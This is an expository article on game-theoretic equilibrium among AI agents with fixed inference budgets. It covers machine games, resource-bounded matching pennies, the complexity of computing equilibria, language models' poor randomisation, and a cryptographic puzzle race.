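# Game-theoretic equilibrium among AI agents with fixed inference budgets

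## Games, best responses and what an inference budget limits

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose outcome depends on what other people or programs decide. Economists use it to analyse auctions, bargaining and price competition. Computer scientists also apply it to AI agents, which are programs that bid, negotiate or divide up work on someone's behalf. Most are now built on a large language model. The theory's central prediction is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player can gain by changing only its own. This prediction assumes that players can work out their best strategies. But an AI agent often has a fixed inference budget, a limit on the computation it can use for each decision, measured in steps, seconds or tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). The agent may therefore be unable to find its equilibrium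 strategy or carry it out.

A game consists of players, the actions each can take, and the payoff each player gets from every combination of actions. Suppose a contractor's agent sends invoices to a client's agent. The contractor can bill honestly or pad the bill, and the client can check the invoice or trust it. The first number in each cell is the contractor's payoff, and the second is the client's.

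| | Client checks | Client trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor bills honestly | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Contractor pads the bill | 0, 1 | 3, 0 |

A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff against what the others do. If the client trusts the contractor, the contractor's best response is to pad its bills. The client's best response to padding is to check, and the contractor's best response to checking is to bill honestly. But if the bills are honest, the client does best to trust, and the cycle starts again, so no pair of fixed actions is stable.

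Players can break the cycle with mixed strategies, choosing among actions at random with set probabilities. If the contractor bills honestly half the time, the client expects 1 from checking and ½ × 2 = 1 from trusting. If the client checks a third of the time, the contractor expects 2 from honesty and ⅔ × 3 = 2 from padding. Neither can do better by switching, so this pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one if players may mix.

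Now suppose the client's agent can toss a fair coin at most four times per invoice. Every probability it can produce is a multiple of 1/16, and the closest it gets to 1/3 is 5/16. Padding then earns the contractor 3 × 11/16, or about 2.06, and a contractor that mixes evenly could gain 1/32 of a point by always padding. The two strategies form an approximate equilibrium, or ε-equilibrium, with ε = 1/32, which means that no player can gain more than ε by changing its own strategy. Exploitability is the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response, and it is zero exactly when the strategies form a Nash equilibrium. Here it is also 1/32, since the client has nothing to gain.

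Agents also tend to have information that the others lack. Game theorists call a player's private information its type. The contractor's type might be the actual cost of the job. A strategy then has to give an action, or a mix of actions, for every type the player could have. The standard model, a Bayesian game, assumes that all players know how likely each combination of types is.

### Budgets in deployed agents

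The simplest budget is a token cap. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, set caps of 2,500 tokens for a box-pushing puzzle, 3,500 tokens for a search task and 160 turns for repairing software, and counted any run that went over as a failure. Other developers limit time, as in the agent sessions with a one-hour cap described in *Distilling Answer Set Programming Theories from Large Language Models* (2026). *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) treats correct, incorrect and missing answers under a cap as separate outcomes. It also points out that the same model can use a different number of tokens each time it answers the same question, so a cap may cut off one attempt but not the next.

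Effort settings, which run from "low" to "max" in many commercial models, are mostly not fixed budgets. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) varied the setting on eight models and found that it works more like a multiplier on computation than an upper limit. On tasks that a model solved at every level, the highest effort cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. Switching reasoning off did not reliably save money. With it off, GPT-5.6-luna made an average of 21.5 calls per task instead of 5.4, and cost 4.58 times as much as at low effort. The mechanisms also differ between models. Qwen3 enforces a cap on thinking by interrupting the model, whereas Kimi K3 and Inkling learned to limit their computation during training, which penalised over-long runs for Kimi K3 and every token for Inkling.

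To plan around its budget, an agent needs to estimate how much more it will use. Lin and colleagues tested this by recording complete runs by five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant, and replaying them turn by turn. At each turn, they asked the same model either to give a range for how much budget it still needed or to say that the task was impossible. Underestimates outnumbered overestimates in all twenty pairings of model and environment. On runs that ended in failure, the models' predictions of success stayed above 70% even after they had used 60% of the budget. Extra training raised the accuracy of a small model's yes-or-no verdicts from 25.5% to about 90%, but its ranges still contained the true figure only 47% of the time.

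Sun and colleagues similarly found that models choosing their own effort level from the task description did not consistently do better than a random choice. Token use may still be predictable even if models are poor at predicting their own, since *Fuel Gauge* (2026) presents a separate predictor that estimates the length of a model's reasoning before it begins. None of these tests used strategic games, though. In a negotiation, the number of tokens an agent needs also depends on the other side's replies, which makes it harder to estimate.

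### Finding, executing and recognising a best response

When a game is given as a table of payoffs, finding a best response to a known opponent takes little work. A player only has to compare the expected payoffs of its individual actions (Li and Li, 2026, *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria*), which for the contractor above means two short sums. Most deployed agents are not given such a table. If two negotiators each make one of five offers in each of ten rounds, a complete plan must name an offer after each of about 2.4 million possible histories of the other side's offers, so there are 5 to the power of about 2.4 million possible plans. An agent may not find the best one, even if it knows exactly how its opponent behaves.

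Knowing the best strategy doesn't help an agent that cannot execute it within its budget. The client's agent with four coin tosses cannot check with probability 1/3, even if it is given the equilibrium. Similarly, an agent may know the right calculation but hit its token cap halfway through.

An agent may also have an answer but be unable to tell whether it is the best one. In one run that Sun and colleagues describe, GPT-5.6-sol at its highest effort reported that its output met a numerical requirement, but the external test rejected it. The low-effort run passed. They then started the model at its lowest effort and retried at the highest only if the output failed an external check, which raised its success on a set of terminal tasks from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut its cost by 17.4%. This works because software tasks come with tests, whereas a bidder in an auction learns whether it won but usually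 not whether a different bid would have earned more.

An inference budget can prevent an agent from finding a best response, executing it or recognising it, and each failure affects equilibrium differently. When agents cannot find a best response, the equilibrium of the original game still exists, and they might reach it with more computation or better training. When they cannot execute a best response, some strategies are no longer available, and the resulting game may have a different equilibrium or none. An agent that cannot recognise a best response may reach equilibrium by luck and then move away from it.

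### Caps, prices, memory and polynomial time

Researchers have modelled limited computation in several ways, and a theorem about one kind of limit need not hold for another. A hard cap is a budget that an agent cannot exceed but can use up without lowering its payoff, so the agent should keep computing within the cap as long as there is anything to gain. A computation penalty sets no cap but lowers the payoff as the agent computes more, so the agent should stop when the next step would gain less than the penalty for taking it. Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, trace work on bounded players to Abraham Neyman, who in 1985 modelled them as finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states. They trace computation penalties to Ariel Rubinstein, who in 1986 let players choose such a machine and made their payoffs depend on its number of states. An automaton's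 states serve as its memory, so limiting them restricts what a player can carry from one move to the next. An agent may run short of memory with plenty of time left.

Polynomial time is a different kind of limit from a fixed budget. A program runs in polynomial time if its number of steps never exceeds a constant times some fixed power of the input's length. This describes how the work grows as inputs get longer, but it doesn't determine whether a program fits the budget on a particular input. Suppose an agent is capped at 10,000 steps and receives an input of length 10. A polynomial-time program that takes $100n^3$ steps would need 100,000 and exceed the cap, while an exponential-time program that takes $2^n$ steps would need only 1,024.

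### Machine games

Halpern and Pass built a framework, the machine game, that covers most of these limits. Each player chooses a program instead of an action. The program receives the player's type and some random bits, and outputs an action. A complexity function assigns a number to each program on each input, which can represent running time, memory use or program length. Payoffs depend on the types, actions and program complexities of all the players, so the model can describe a player that only wants to be faster than its rival.

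Equilibrium keeps its usual form. Write $U_i(M_i, M_{-i})$ for player $i$'s expected payoff when it uses program $M_i$ and the others use $M_{-i}$. The programs form an ε-equilibrium if, for every player $i$ and every alternative program $M'_i$ that the game allows,

$$U_i(M_i, M_{-i}) \ge U_i(M'_i, M_{-i}) - \varepsilon.$$

With ε = 0 this is a Nash equilibrium. Nash's existence theorem does not carry over automatically. Halpern and Pass show that rock-paper-scissors has no equilibrium if using a program that randomises reduces a player's payoff more than using one that does not.

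Much here depends on Halpern and Pass's assumption that running a program reduces a player's payoff but choosing one does not. They also assume that everyone already knows the size of this reduction for each program. They acknowledge this and defend the model for settings in which players have enough experience or theory to know how the programs behave. In *Algorithmic Rationality*, a shorter 2011 article with the same main title, they add that the model also gives players their list of options, although a chess player, for instance, has to work to find interesting lines of play.

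A firm that has tuned one bidding program over millions of auctions comes fairly close to this picture. A language-model agent in an unfamiliar game does not, because it has to choose its approach during the game, using the same token budget, and with the poor sense of its own token use that Lin and colleagues measured. An equilibrium of the machine game describes where that agent's search for an approach would end if searching used none of the budget.

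Halpern and Pass use a one-player game to show how strange best responses become when computation affects the payoff. The player receives a random odd number of about 100 binary digits and must say whether it is prime. A right answer earns 2, a wrong one loses 1,000, and "playing safe" earns 1 either way. A program that takes less than 2 units of time incurs no penalty, and a slower one loses 2. Printing a fixed answer takes 1 unit, while testing whether the number is prime always takes more than 2.

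A program that tests the number therefore nets 2 − 2 = 0. A program that always prints "composite" does worse, losing about 27 on average, because roughly one in 35 of these numbers is prime. The best program to choose in advance plays safe every time and earns 1.

But if the number is prime, the best response to that particular number is to print "prime", which takes 1 unit of time and earns 2. In an ordinary Bayesian game, a strategy that is best overall is also best for each type, because a player that could do better for one type would change its strategy for that type. Here the program would first have to recognise the number, which takes longer than the time it can use without penalty. Researchers who score an agent's answer against the best answer in hindsight may therefore be holding it to a standard that no program could meet within the agent's budget.

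### How hard it is to compute an equilibrium

Two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, are the easy case. Let $R_{ij}$ be the row player's payoff when it plays row $i$ and its opponent plays column $j$. The row player looks for probabilities $x_i$ and the largest number $v$ such that

$$\sum_i x_i R_{ij} \ge v \quad \text{for every column } j.$$

This is a linear program, which standard methods solve in polynomial time. Here $v$ is the payoff the player can guarantee whatever its opponent does. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) proves, however, that with two players on each side, even finding a close approximation to equilibrium is PPAD-complete.

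PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, but one that may be hard to find. Its model problem is an enormous network of one-way lines, in which each point has at most one predecessor and one successor. Given the start of one line, the task is to find another endpoint. Another endpoint must exist, but following the line to reach it may take exponentially many steps. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, and then Chen, Deng and Teng for two players, proved that computing a Nash equilibrium is complete for this class, so a fast method for finding equilibria would give a fast method for every problem in it. Most researchers doubt that such a method exists, but no one has proved it impossible. With three players, an exact equilibrium is even harder to compute because its probabilities may be irrational. *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (2026) gives the standard classification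 of this problem as complete for a class called FIXP.

Settling for an approximate equilibrium helps only to a limited extent. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, as is standard in complexity theory, Li and Li's polynomial-time algorithm from October 2026 guarantees an ε of about 0.3095 in any two-player game, down from the previous record of 1/3. Such guarantees are loose. In the invoice example, honest billing with a trusting client is already a 1/3-equilibrium, even though the contractor would immediately stop billing honestly.

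For a smaller constant ε, the known general method searches through mixtures of few actions. *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (Golowich, 2026) gives its running time as $N^{O((\log N)/\varepsilon^2)}$ for $N$ actions per player. Ignoring constants, the exponent is around 460 for 100 actions and ε = 0.1. *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (Aviad Rubinstein, 2016) shows that for some constant ε, no method can do much better as $N$ grows if the model problem for PPAD takes roughly exponential time, a condition called PPAD-ETH. Under the same condition, *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that for every ε below 1, the value at which any strategies would qualify, there is a number of players at which no polynomial-time method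 works for all games.

The name of that condition recalls the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a similar conjecture about the logic problem 3-SAT. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* refuted ETH in October 2026 with a proof that has a formal, computer-checkable version, and OpenAI obtained a similar result independently. The hardness results for equilibrium still stand for now because, as Deng and colleagues explain, the new algorithms save only small factors in the exponent, which PPAD-ETH already allowed for. OpenAI also strengthened the case for hardness in 2026 by proving the "PCP for PPAD" conjecture, one of the two assumptions behind a sharper lower bound by Golowich. Linear programming still solves two-player zero-sum games, and finding an equilibrium in general is still PPAD-complete.

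The ETH episode also shows that such theorems settle little about any one game of fixed size. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026), calculated from OpenAI's own parameters that its algorithm is exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. No computer could store a larger input. Conversely, hardness results rule out a single method that is fast on all large games, but any particular game may still be easy. The invoice game, for example, takes two short equations. For any one finite game, there is a program that already contains an equilibrium strategy, or a close approximation to one, and only has to look it up. The hard part is finding that program, and Halpern and Pass do not count the computation this search takes.

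## Matching pennies with a fixed number of steps

The invoice game has an equilibrium only in mixed strategies. But a program needs computation to mix, because it has to draw random bits and act on them. Halpern, Pass and Reichman (2018), in *On the Non-Existence of Nash Equilibrium in Games with Resource-Bounded Players*, show that this small requirement can rule out equilibrium altogether. Their theorem holds for every hard cap above two steps, so giving each agent a million steps instead of ten does not restore equilibrium.

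Alice and Bob each choose a program that may run for at most $T$ steps. Each program first prints a bit. As in matching pennies, Alice wins this stage if the bits match, and Bob wins if they differ. In the second stage, each program prints as many more characters as its remaining steps allow, and the player whose program prints more wins. The loser of each stage pays the winner 1, but nobody pays in the second stage if the counts are equal. Printing a character takes one step, and drawing a random bit with any chosen bias takes at least one.

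Suppose $T = 10$. A program that contains a fixed bit prints it in one step and has nine steps left for characters, while a program that draws a random bit before choosing has at most eight. A player therefore cannot both be unpredictable and print nine characters. Here are four of the possible pairs of programs.

| Alice's program | Bob's program | Payoffs (Alice, Bob) | Gain from switching |
|---|---|---|---|
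| Fixed bit, 9 characters | Same fixed bit, 9 characters | 1, −1 | Bob can gain 2 |
| Fair coin, 8 characters | Fixed bit, 9 characters | −1, 1 | Alice can gain 2 |
| Fair coin, 8 characters | Fair coin, 8 characters | 0, 0 | Each can gain 1 |
| Fair coin, 8 characters | Fair coin, 7 characters | 1, −1 | Bob can gain 2 |

### Why no pair of programs is stable

The proof must also cover every other pair of programs. If neither program draws a random bit before choosing, both bits are predictable and one player is certain to lose the pennies. That player can turn its loss of 1 into a win of 1 by switching its bit and printing nine characters.

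Now suppose that Alice's program does draw a random bit (the argument for Bob is the same). She can switch to a program that prints her best fixed reply to Bob and then nine characters. Her payoff from the pennies doesn't fall, because a mixture of two actions never earns more than the better of them. What happens to the bonus depends on Bob's count:

- If Bob prints nine characters, Alice was losing the bonus and now ties, so she gains at least 1.
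- If Bob prints eight or fewer and the counts were equal, she now wins the bonus and gains at least 1.
- If Bob prints eight or fewer and already held the bonus, perhaps because he drew one random bit and she drew two, she takes it from him and gains at least 2.
- If Alice already held the bonus, she may have nothing to gain. But Bob can switch to a fixed reply with nine characters, take the bonus from her and gain at least 2.

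In their proof, Halpern and colleagues claim that Bob gains whenever he prints fewer than nine characters. This can be false when Bob already holds the bonus, but Alice can gain in that case, so the theorem still holds.

A shorter argument shows how large the gain must be. Bob always has a reply that earns him at least 1. If Alice's bit is fixed, he can beat it and still print nine characters. If it is random, he can at least break even on the pennies and win the bonus. Alice has such a reply to Bob for the same reasons. With $M_A$ and $M_B$ for their current programs,

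$$\max_{M'} U_A(M', M_B) \ge 1, \qquad \max_{M'} U_B(M_A, M') \ge 1, \qquad U_A(M_A, M_B) + U_B(M_A, M_B) = 0.$$

Since the current payoffs add up to zero, at least one player earns 0 or less and could gain at least 1 by switching strategies. So no ε-equilibrium exists for any ε below 1. At ε = 1, there is an ε-equilibrium in which both players toss fair coins and print eight characters.

This bound assumes that losers pay winners, which makes the game zero-sum. Halpern and colleagues call the game zero-sum, but their description of the payoffs mentions only what the winner gets. If losers get nothing, the result is weaker. There is still no exact equilibrium, but there is a 1/3-equilibrium in which Bob prints a fixed bit and nine characters, while Alice matches his bit with probability 2/3 and prints eight characters. Alice could gain 1/3 by always matching, and Bob could gain 1/3 by changing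 his bit.

The all-or-nothing bonus matters more. If each extra character were worth only $1/T$, two players tossing fair coins could each gain just $1/T$ by switching to fixed bits, and their play would come closer to equilibrium as the budget grew. The theorem therefore applies to races, in which one step can decide who wins, and has little bearing on agents that save only a small amount by stopping early.

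### Why Nash's theorem does not apply

Nash's theorem requires that players have a finite list of actions, that they can use every mixture of those actions, and that a mixture of best responses is itself a best response. In Alice and Bob's game, some mixtures exceed the budget. "Print 0, then nine characters" and "print 1, then nine characters" each take ten steps, but tossing a coin to choose between them takes eleven, one more than the budget allows. Halpern and colleagues point out that limiting the players to a finite set of programs doesn't help, because mixing still uses computation.

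An equilibrium exists again if the developers randomize instead of the programs. Suppose Alice's developer installs one of the two ten-step programs at random, and Bob's developer does the same. Each player's expected payoff is then 0, and neither can gain by switching programs, because any program breaks even on the pennies against a fair coin and none can print more than nine characters.

### Rock-paper-scissors and the price of a coin

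A shortage of random bits does much less harm when leftover steps are worth nothing. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each action with probability exactly 1/3. Ten fair coin tosses can't produce these probabilities, because their 1,024 equally likely outcomes can't be split into three equal groups. The same is true of the four tosses in the invoice game, which have 16 outcomes.

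A program limited to ten coin tosses can nearly equalize its chances of playing rock, paper and scissors with a method that Halpern and Pass describe. The program tosses the coin twice and plays rock on two heads, paper on heads then tails, and scissors on tails then heads. On two tails it tries again. Ten tosses allow five attempts, which all fail with probability $1/4^5 = 1/1024$. If the program then plays rock, its probabilities are 342/1,024 for rock and 341/1,024 each for paper and scissors. An opponent that always plays paper wins with probability 342/1,024 and loses with probability 341/1,024, so it gains 1/1,024 per game on average.

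If both players use this method, they are in an ε-equilibrium with ε = 1/1,024, and each extra pair of tosses divides ε by four. The equilibrium is never exact under a fixed limit on tosses, but raising the limit brings the players as close to exact as they like. This differs from Alice and Bob's game, where a larger budget never brings the players any closer. The limit here applies to every decision. A budget that restricted only the average number of tosses could allow exact equilibrium, because without a cap the method produces exact thirds and takes fewer than three tosses on average.

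The version mentioned earlier, in which randomising lowers a player's payoff, has no equilibrium for a similar reason. Halpern and Pass subtract 1 from a player's payoff for using a fixed action and 2 for randomising. A player that randomises could therefore switch to its best fixed reply, do at least as well in the game itself, and avoid the extra deduction of 1. But if both play fixed actions, at least one of them could switch to the action that beats the other's. The same argument works for any extra deduction, however small. However, if both players mix evenly, neither can gain more than the extra deduction by switching, so an extra deduction of 0.001 leaves a 0.001-equilibrium.

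Players may also be able to use fewer random bits. A pseudorandom generator is a fixed procedure that expands a short random seed into a long sequence, which an observer with limited computation can predict only slightly better than chance. Halpern and Pass apply this to tennis, where Mark Walker and John Wooders found that even professionals change the direction of their serves too often. In Halpern and Pass's model, the server can use only a few random bits and expands them with a generator. The receiver could try to predict the next serve, but the computation would lower the receiver's payoff by more than the slight edge would raise it. It is then an equilibrium for the server to rely on the generator and for the receiver not to bother predicting. However, the seed has to be long enough that an opponent can't test every possible value, and a ten-bit seed has only 1,024.

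### When randomising is free

Halpern and Pass prove that an equilibrium exists under fairly mild conditions if the computation used to randomize is not counted. Players have a finite set of deterministic programs and a finite set of types, and they can choose among the programs at random. Only the chosen program's own computation counts. The proof treats each program as an action in an ordinary finite game and applies Nash's theorem. The remaining step is to show that a machine can sample from the resulting mixture, which requires computable payoffs and type probabilities. Alice and Bob's game meets these conditions if the coin toss does not count toward their step limit.

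Their other existence theorem assumes that computation doesn't affect payoffs, but the proof still has to deal with equilibrium probabilities that may be irrational, which a program can't write out in full. Halpern and Pass show that at least one equilibrium has probabilities that a program can calculate to any accuracy it needs. To play it, the program assigns each action an interval between 0 and 1, then draws the binary digits of a random number until they determine which interval the number falls in. This stops eventually with probability 1, but there may be no fixed number of steps that is always enough, so the theorem doesn't cover agents with $T$ steps. An approximate equilibrium is easier to play, because short rational probabilities are enough for any ε above 0.

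In 2019 Halpern, Pass and Reichman published a revised version of their paper, *On the existence of Nash Equilibrium in games with resource-bounded players*, which shows that every game of the kind they study has an ε-equilibrium if players can use any program, with no limit on its running time. These games come in sequences, but each game is finite, so a program with unlimited time can find an approximate equilibrium and play it. The paper keeps the negative result for $T$ steps, along with a separate one for polynomial-time players.

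Halpern and Pass also defend free randomness with an argument from the game theorist Robert Aumann. A mixed strategy can describe what other players believe about an agent, even if the agent never randomises. Suppose that half the agents in a market always print 0 and the other half always print 1. An opponent that can't tell them apart is in the same position as one facing a fair coin. This works only if the agents differ. If most of them run on the same language model and it always prints 0, their opponents will soon learn to expect 0.

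### Agents that repeat a sequence

The model in *Will AI Trade?* (Li and Deng, 2025) has no random draws. Each player commits in advance to an infinite sequence of actions that eventually repeats the same block forever, and the length of the block represents the player's computing power. Li and Deng justify this by arguing that a program with finite memory and no outside source of randomness must eventually repeat itself. They apply the model to matching pennies, where the winner of each round gets 1 and the loser gets 0, and they score each player by average payoff.

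Suppose first that both players have blocks of equal length. Each position in one player's block then meets the same position in the other's block in every cycle. At least one player averages at most 1/2, but could have earned 1 by choosing the block that wins every round. That player could therefore gain at least 1/2 by switching, however long the blocks are.

Slightly unequal blocks remove most of this gain. Suppose the player that wants to match repeats heads-tails and the other repeats heads-tails-tails. Over six rounds, each position in the short block meets each position in the long one exactly once, so each player in effect faces a mixed strategy. The matching player averages 1/2 and could earn 2/3 by always playing tails, a gain of 1/6. The other player faces an even mix and can't gain by deviating. With blocks of 100 and 101, the largest gain can be as small as 1/202. Li and Deng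 prove a general version for players whose block lengths grow without limit while the relative difference between them shrinks to zero. Such players can approach equilibrium in every finite two-player game if and only if their block lengths eventually always differ.

Li and Deng then drop the requirement that players use their full block length. With shorter blocks allowed, matching pennies has no equilibrium, whatever the players' computing power. The player with the longer block can always copy the other's block length and win every round. If it currently earns less than 2/3, it gains more than 1/3 by doing so. If it earns at least 2/3, the other player earns at most 1/3 and can reverse all its actions to earn at least 2/3. Either way, one player can gain at least 1/3 by changing its strategy.

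Li and Deng interpret equilibrium as a market without trade, and the lack of equilibrium as continuing trade. This interpretation goes well beyond the mathematics, since matching pennies has no goods or prices, and the players commit to their sequences once and never adjust them. The result also depends on the players having no randomness at all. If each player could toss one fair coin before the start and swap heads and tails throughout its sequence when the coin lands tails, its expected payoff would be 1/2 against any opposing sequence. Neither player could then gain by switching, even if their blocks were equally long.

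### Randomness in language models

Language models seem to have this randomness already. A model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and separate software then draws one token. The draw uses no tokens. If Alice were a language model that gave "0" and "1" a probability of 1/2 each, she could randomise and still print nine characters.

The difficulty is getting the model to produce the right probabilities. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-8B for a random digit, with reasoning switched off, and read the probabilities of its first token. Two digits together had 97% of the probability. Before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, the model's probabilities were much closer to even, at 5% to 14% per digit. Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how even the token probabilities are,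 did not solve the problem.

Gu and colleagues also tested a game in which the model chooses one of four servers to inspect and an attacker chooses one to attack. They told the models to select each server with equal probability, so the models didn't have to work out a strategy. Inspecting each server equally often would let the attacker succeed 75% of the time. Over 1,024 separate calls, Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected one server 70% of the time and another 0.1% of the time. An attacker that knew each model's frequencies could succeed in 99.9% of attacks against Gemini 3.1 Pro and 96.6% against Gemini 3 Flash.

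The failure occurs across model families. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) gave models 448 random processes to imitate, took 100 separate answers for each, and tested whether the answers could plausibly have come from the right distribution. A perfect sampler would pass every time, but no model passed on more than 40% of the problems. GPT-5.4 passed on 15.18% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 4.7%. The main test switched reasoning off and capped most answers at 64 tokens. Allowing reasoning and up to 4,096 tokens helped somewhat.

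Reasoning can make models worse at randomizing between two actions. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, told six models to choose one letter with a given probability and another letter otherwise. With reasoning, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the likelier letter every time unless the odds were even, and GPT-6 Luna did so in all but 6 of 960 replies. Qwen3.8's average error was 9.1 percentage points when it answered immediately and 18.4 when it reasoned first. The models probably settle on an action while reasoning, so sampling the final token adds little randomness.

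Foster's other experiment was a version of matching pennies in which one of the row player's prizes was two, four or eight times the base prize. The row player should still mix evenly, because its mix has to keep the column player indifferent and the column player's prizes haven't changed. When the prize was eight times the base, all six models chose the option that could win it in 95% to 99.7% of replies. Human subjects did so 96% of the time in an earlier experiment by Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt.

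In the sample of reasoning that Foster read, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 worked out the equilibrium correctly in all 28 of their replies and then argued for a single action. In one reply, Gemma 4 noted that it would flip a coin in equilibrium, then wrote "But since I have to pick one" and chose the large prize. Even in this small game, a trial run with a cap of 16,384 tokens was too short for Qwen3.8 in 285 of 3,024 replies, and Foster then doubled the cap.

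These tests mostly used a fresh conversation for each choice. An agent in a repeated game can see its past choices, which creates a different weakness. When the six models in Foster's tests made ten choices in a row at even odds, five of them switched letters 80% to 99% of the time, so an opponent could win most rounds by betting on a switch. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, while a fair coin would produce that split in about 12 of 48.

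Asking for many values in one response has similar problems. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) points out that such a test can't show whether a model samples independently across separate calls. Gu and colleagues found that some lists generated this way repeated every ten values, similar to the blocks in Li and Deng's model.

### What usable randomness costs

Models do much better with a random number from outside. When Gu and colleagues put one in the prompt, Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters converted it into an even choice among ten digits, though they used reasoning tokens to do so. Models could also run a simple random number generator by hand if the prompt contained its code and a seed. Gemini 2.5 Pro got the right digit 94.3% of the time, but Gu and colleagues consider this method too computationally demanding for agents that have to randomise often.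 The seed must also come from outside, since models that chose their own seeds favoured certain values.

*Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) instead reduces coin-flip bias through prompting, using a version of rejection sampling, which proposes values and keeps only some of them. Each rejected value adds computation.

A tool that draws random numbers is more practical but needs careful setup. When Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write and run code, the environment apparently reset the generator to the same seed each time, so separate runs produced the same number. Telling the model to seed the generator from the clock fixed this for Gemini 3.0 Pro but not always for Gemini 2.5. When Foster gave the models a working generator, their average error in following stated probabilities fell to 3 points or less, about what chance alone would produce.

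For most of these models, a token draw uses none of the budget but is unreliable, while a reliable draw uses part of it. That is close to the assumption behind the fixed-step theorem. A developer can instead have the model state its probabilities once and let the surrounding software make the draw, so that the draw does not count against the agent's budget, as in Halpern and Pass's existence theorem.

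The model still has to choose the right probabilities, or at least decide to randomise. In Foster's matching pennies game, Claude Haiku 5.5 used the generator in nearly every decision, and an opponent had no statistically detectable way to profit from its choices. The same was true of GPT-6 Luna. Gemma 4 used the generator in 98% of decisions when the prizes were symmetric, but in only 7% when the large prize was four or eight times the base. Against Gemma 4 and the three remaining models, an opponent that had learned their habits could earn about 4% to 14% more than its equilibrium payoff.

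## Players who choose their own budgets: a puzzle race and a market for inference

Alice and Bob had the same fixed budget and could only decide how to use it. Developers of AI agents often choose the budget as well, and a developer whose rival buys more computation may want to buy more too. Whether this escalation ends depends on what developers gain from the extra computation. It never ends in a puzzle race that Halpern, Pass and Reichman analysed, but it does end in a market where companies sell answers from language models.

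### One-way functions

The puzzles in the race come from cryptography. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert. For example, multiplying two large primes is quick, but recovering the primes from their product takes far longer with any published method for ordinary computers.

To set a puzzle with a one-way function $f$, someone draws a random secret $x$ of $k$ bits and reveals only $f(x)$. A player solves the puzzle by finding any string $z$ with $f(z) = f(x)$. Trying all $2^k$ possible secrets always works, but Halpern and colleagues assume that, for all large enough $k$, a program that runs for at most $2^{k/30}$ steps succeeds with probability below $2^{-k/10}$. If this holds for a 300-bit secret, a program that runs for at most 1,024 steps succeeds with probability below one in a billion.

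### Why a longer running time always wins

Suppose two players each name a whole number, and the higher number wins. This game has no equilibrium, because a player that isn't winning could always have named a higher number. Halpern and colleagues reproduce it with running times instead of numbers.

In the game of size $n$, both players receive the same $\log_2 n$ puzzles (rounded up). The secret in puzzle $i$ has $i \log_2 n$ bits, so exhaustive search takes about $n^i$ guesses. With $n = 1{,}024$ there are ten puzzles, including these four.

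| Puzzle | Bits in the secret | Possible secrets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 20 | About 1 million |
| 3 | 30 | About 1 billion |
| 10 | 100 | About $10^{30}$ |

The player that solves more puzzles wins 1 from the other, and in a tie both get 0. Players may use any polynomial-time program. Each puzzle has a polynomial-time program that solves it, since $n^i$ is a polynomial for any fixed $i$. But the number of puzzles grows with $n$, so the time needed for exhaustive search on all of them eventually exceeds every polynomial.

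Suppose that both players use programs that take at most $n^2$ steps. The proof that this isn't an equilibrium has three steps:

1. Neither program can solve puzzle 120, except with a tiny probability. Its secret has $k = 120 \log_2 n$ bits, so the function resists any program that takes up to $2^{k/30} = n^4$ steps. A player's program therefore succeeds with probability below $n^{-12}$. If it did better, an attacker could break the function by making up the other puzzles, putting the real one in position 120 and running the player's program.
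2. Later puzzles are even harder, and the chance of solving any of them shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. Each player almost certainly solves at most 119 puzzles.
3. Exhaustive search solves the first 120 puzzles in fewer than $n^{121}$ steps for large $n$. This is enormously slower but still polynomial, so the rules allow it, and it almost certainly wins.

The same steps work for any starting exponent, so each player always has a reply worth nearly 1. Because the race is zero-sum, this rules out an ε-equilibrium for any ε below 1, as in Alice and Bob's game. If players could run for as long as they liked, both could solve every puzzle, and the resulting tie would be an equilibrium.

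The theorem describes what happens as games grow without limit. A game with 120 puzzles needs an $n$ above $2^{119}$, or about $7 \times 10^{35}$, so no real agents will play it. The theorem shows that "polynomial time" is too loose a limit to guarantee an equilibrium, but it doesn't cover agents with a fixed number of steps.

### Does the cryptographic assumption still hold?

No one has proved that one-way functions exist, and the race needs an especially strong kind. Halpern and colleagues note that such functions exist if an earlier assumption by the cryptographer Hoeteck Wee is correct. The assumption must be this strong to keep each puzzle's difficulty between two powers of $n$, with the upper one set by exhaustive search and the lower one by the function's security.

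The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 narrows the assumption but doesn't overturn it. A solver can rewrite a puzzle as a 3-SAT problem, with variables for the bits of the secret and for each elementary operation in computing $f$. If the number of operations is proportional to $k$, so is the number of variables, and Anthropic's algorithm solves the problem in $2^{o(k)}$ steps. For large $k$ this is less than $2^{k/30}$, so such a function isn't secure enough for the theorem. But the theorem also allows slower functions. If $f$ takes $k^2$ operations, the algorithm's guarantee is only $2^{o(k^2)}$ steps, which may be worse than trying all $2^k$ secrets.

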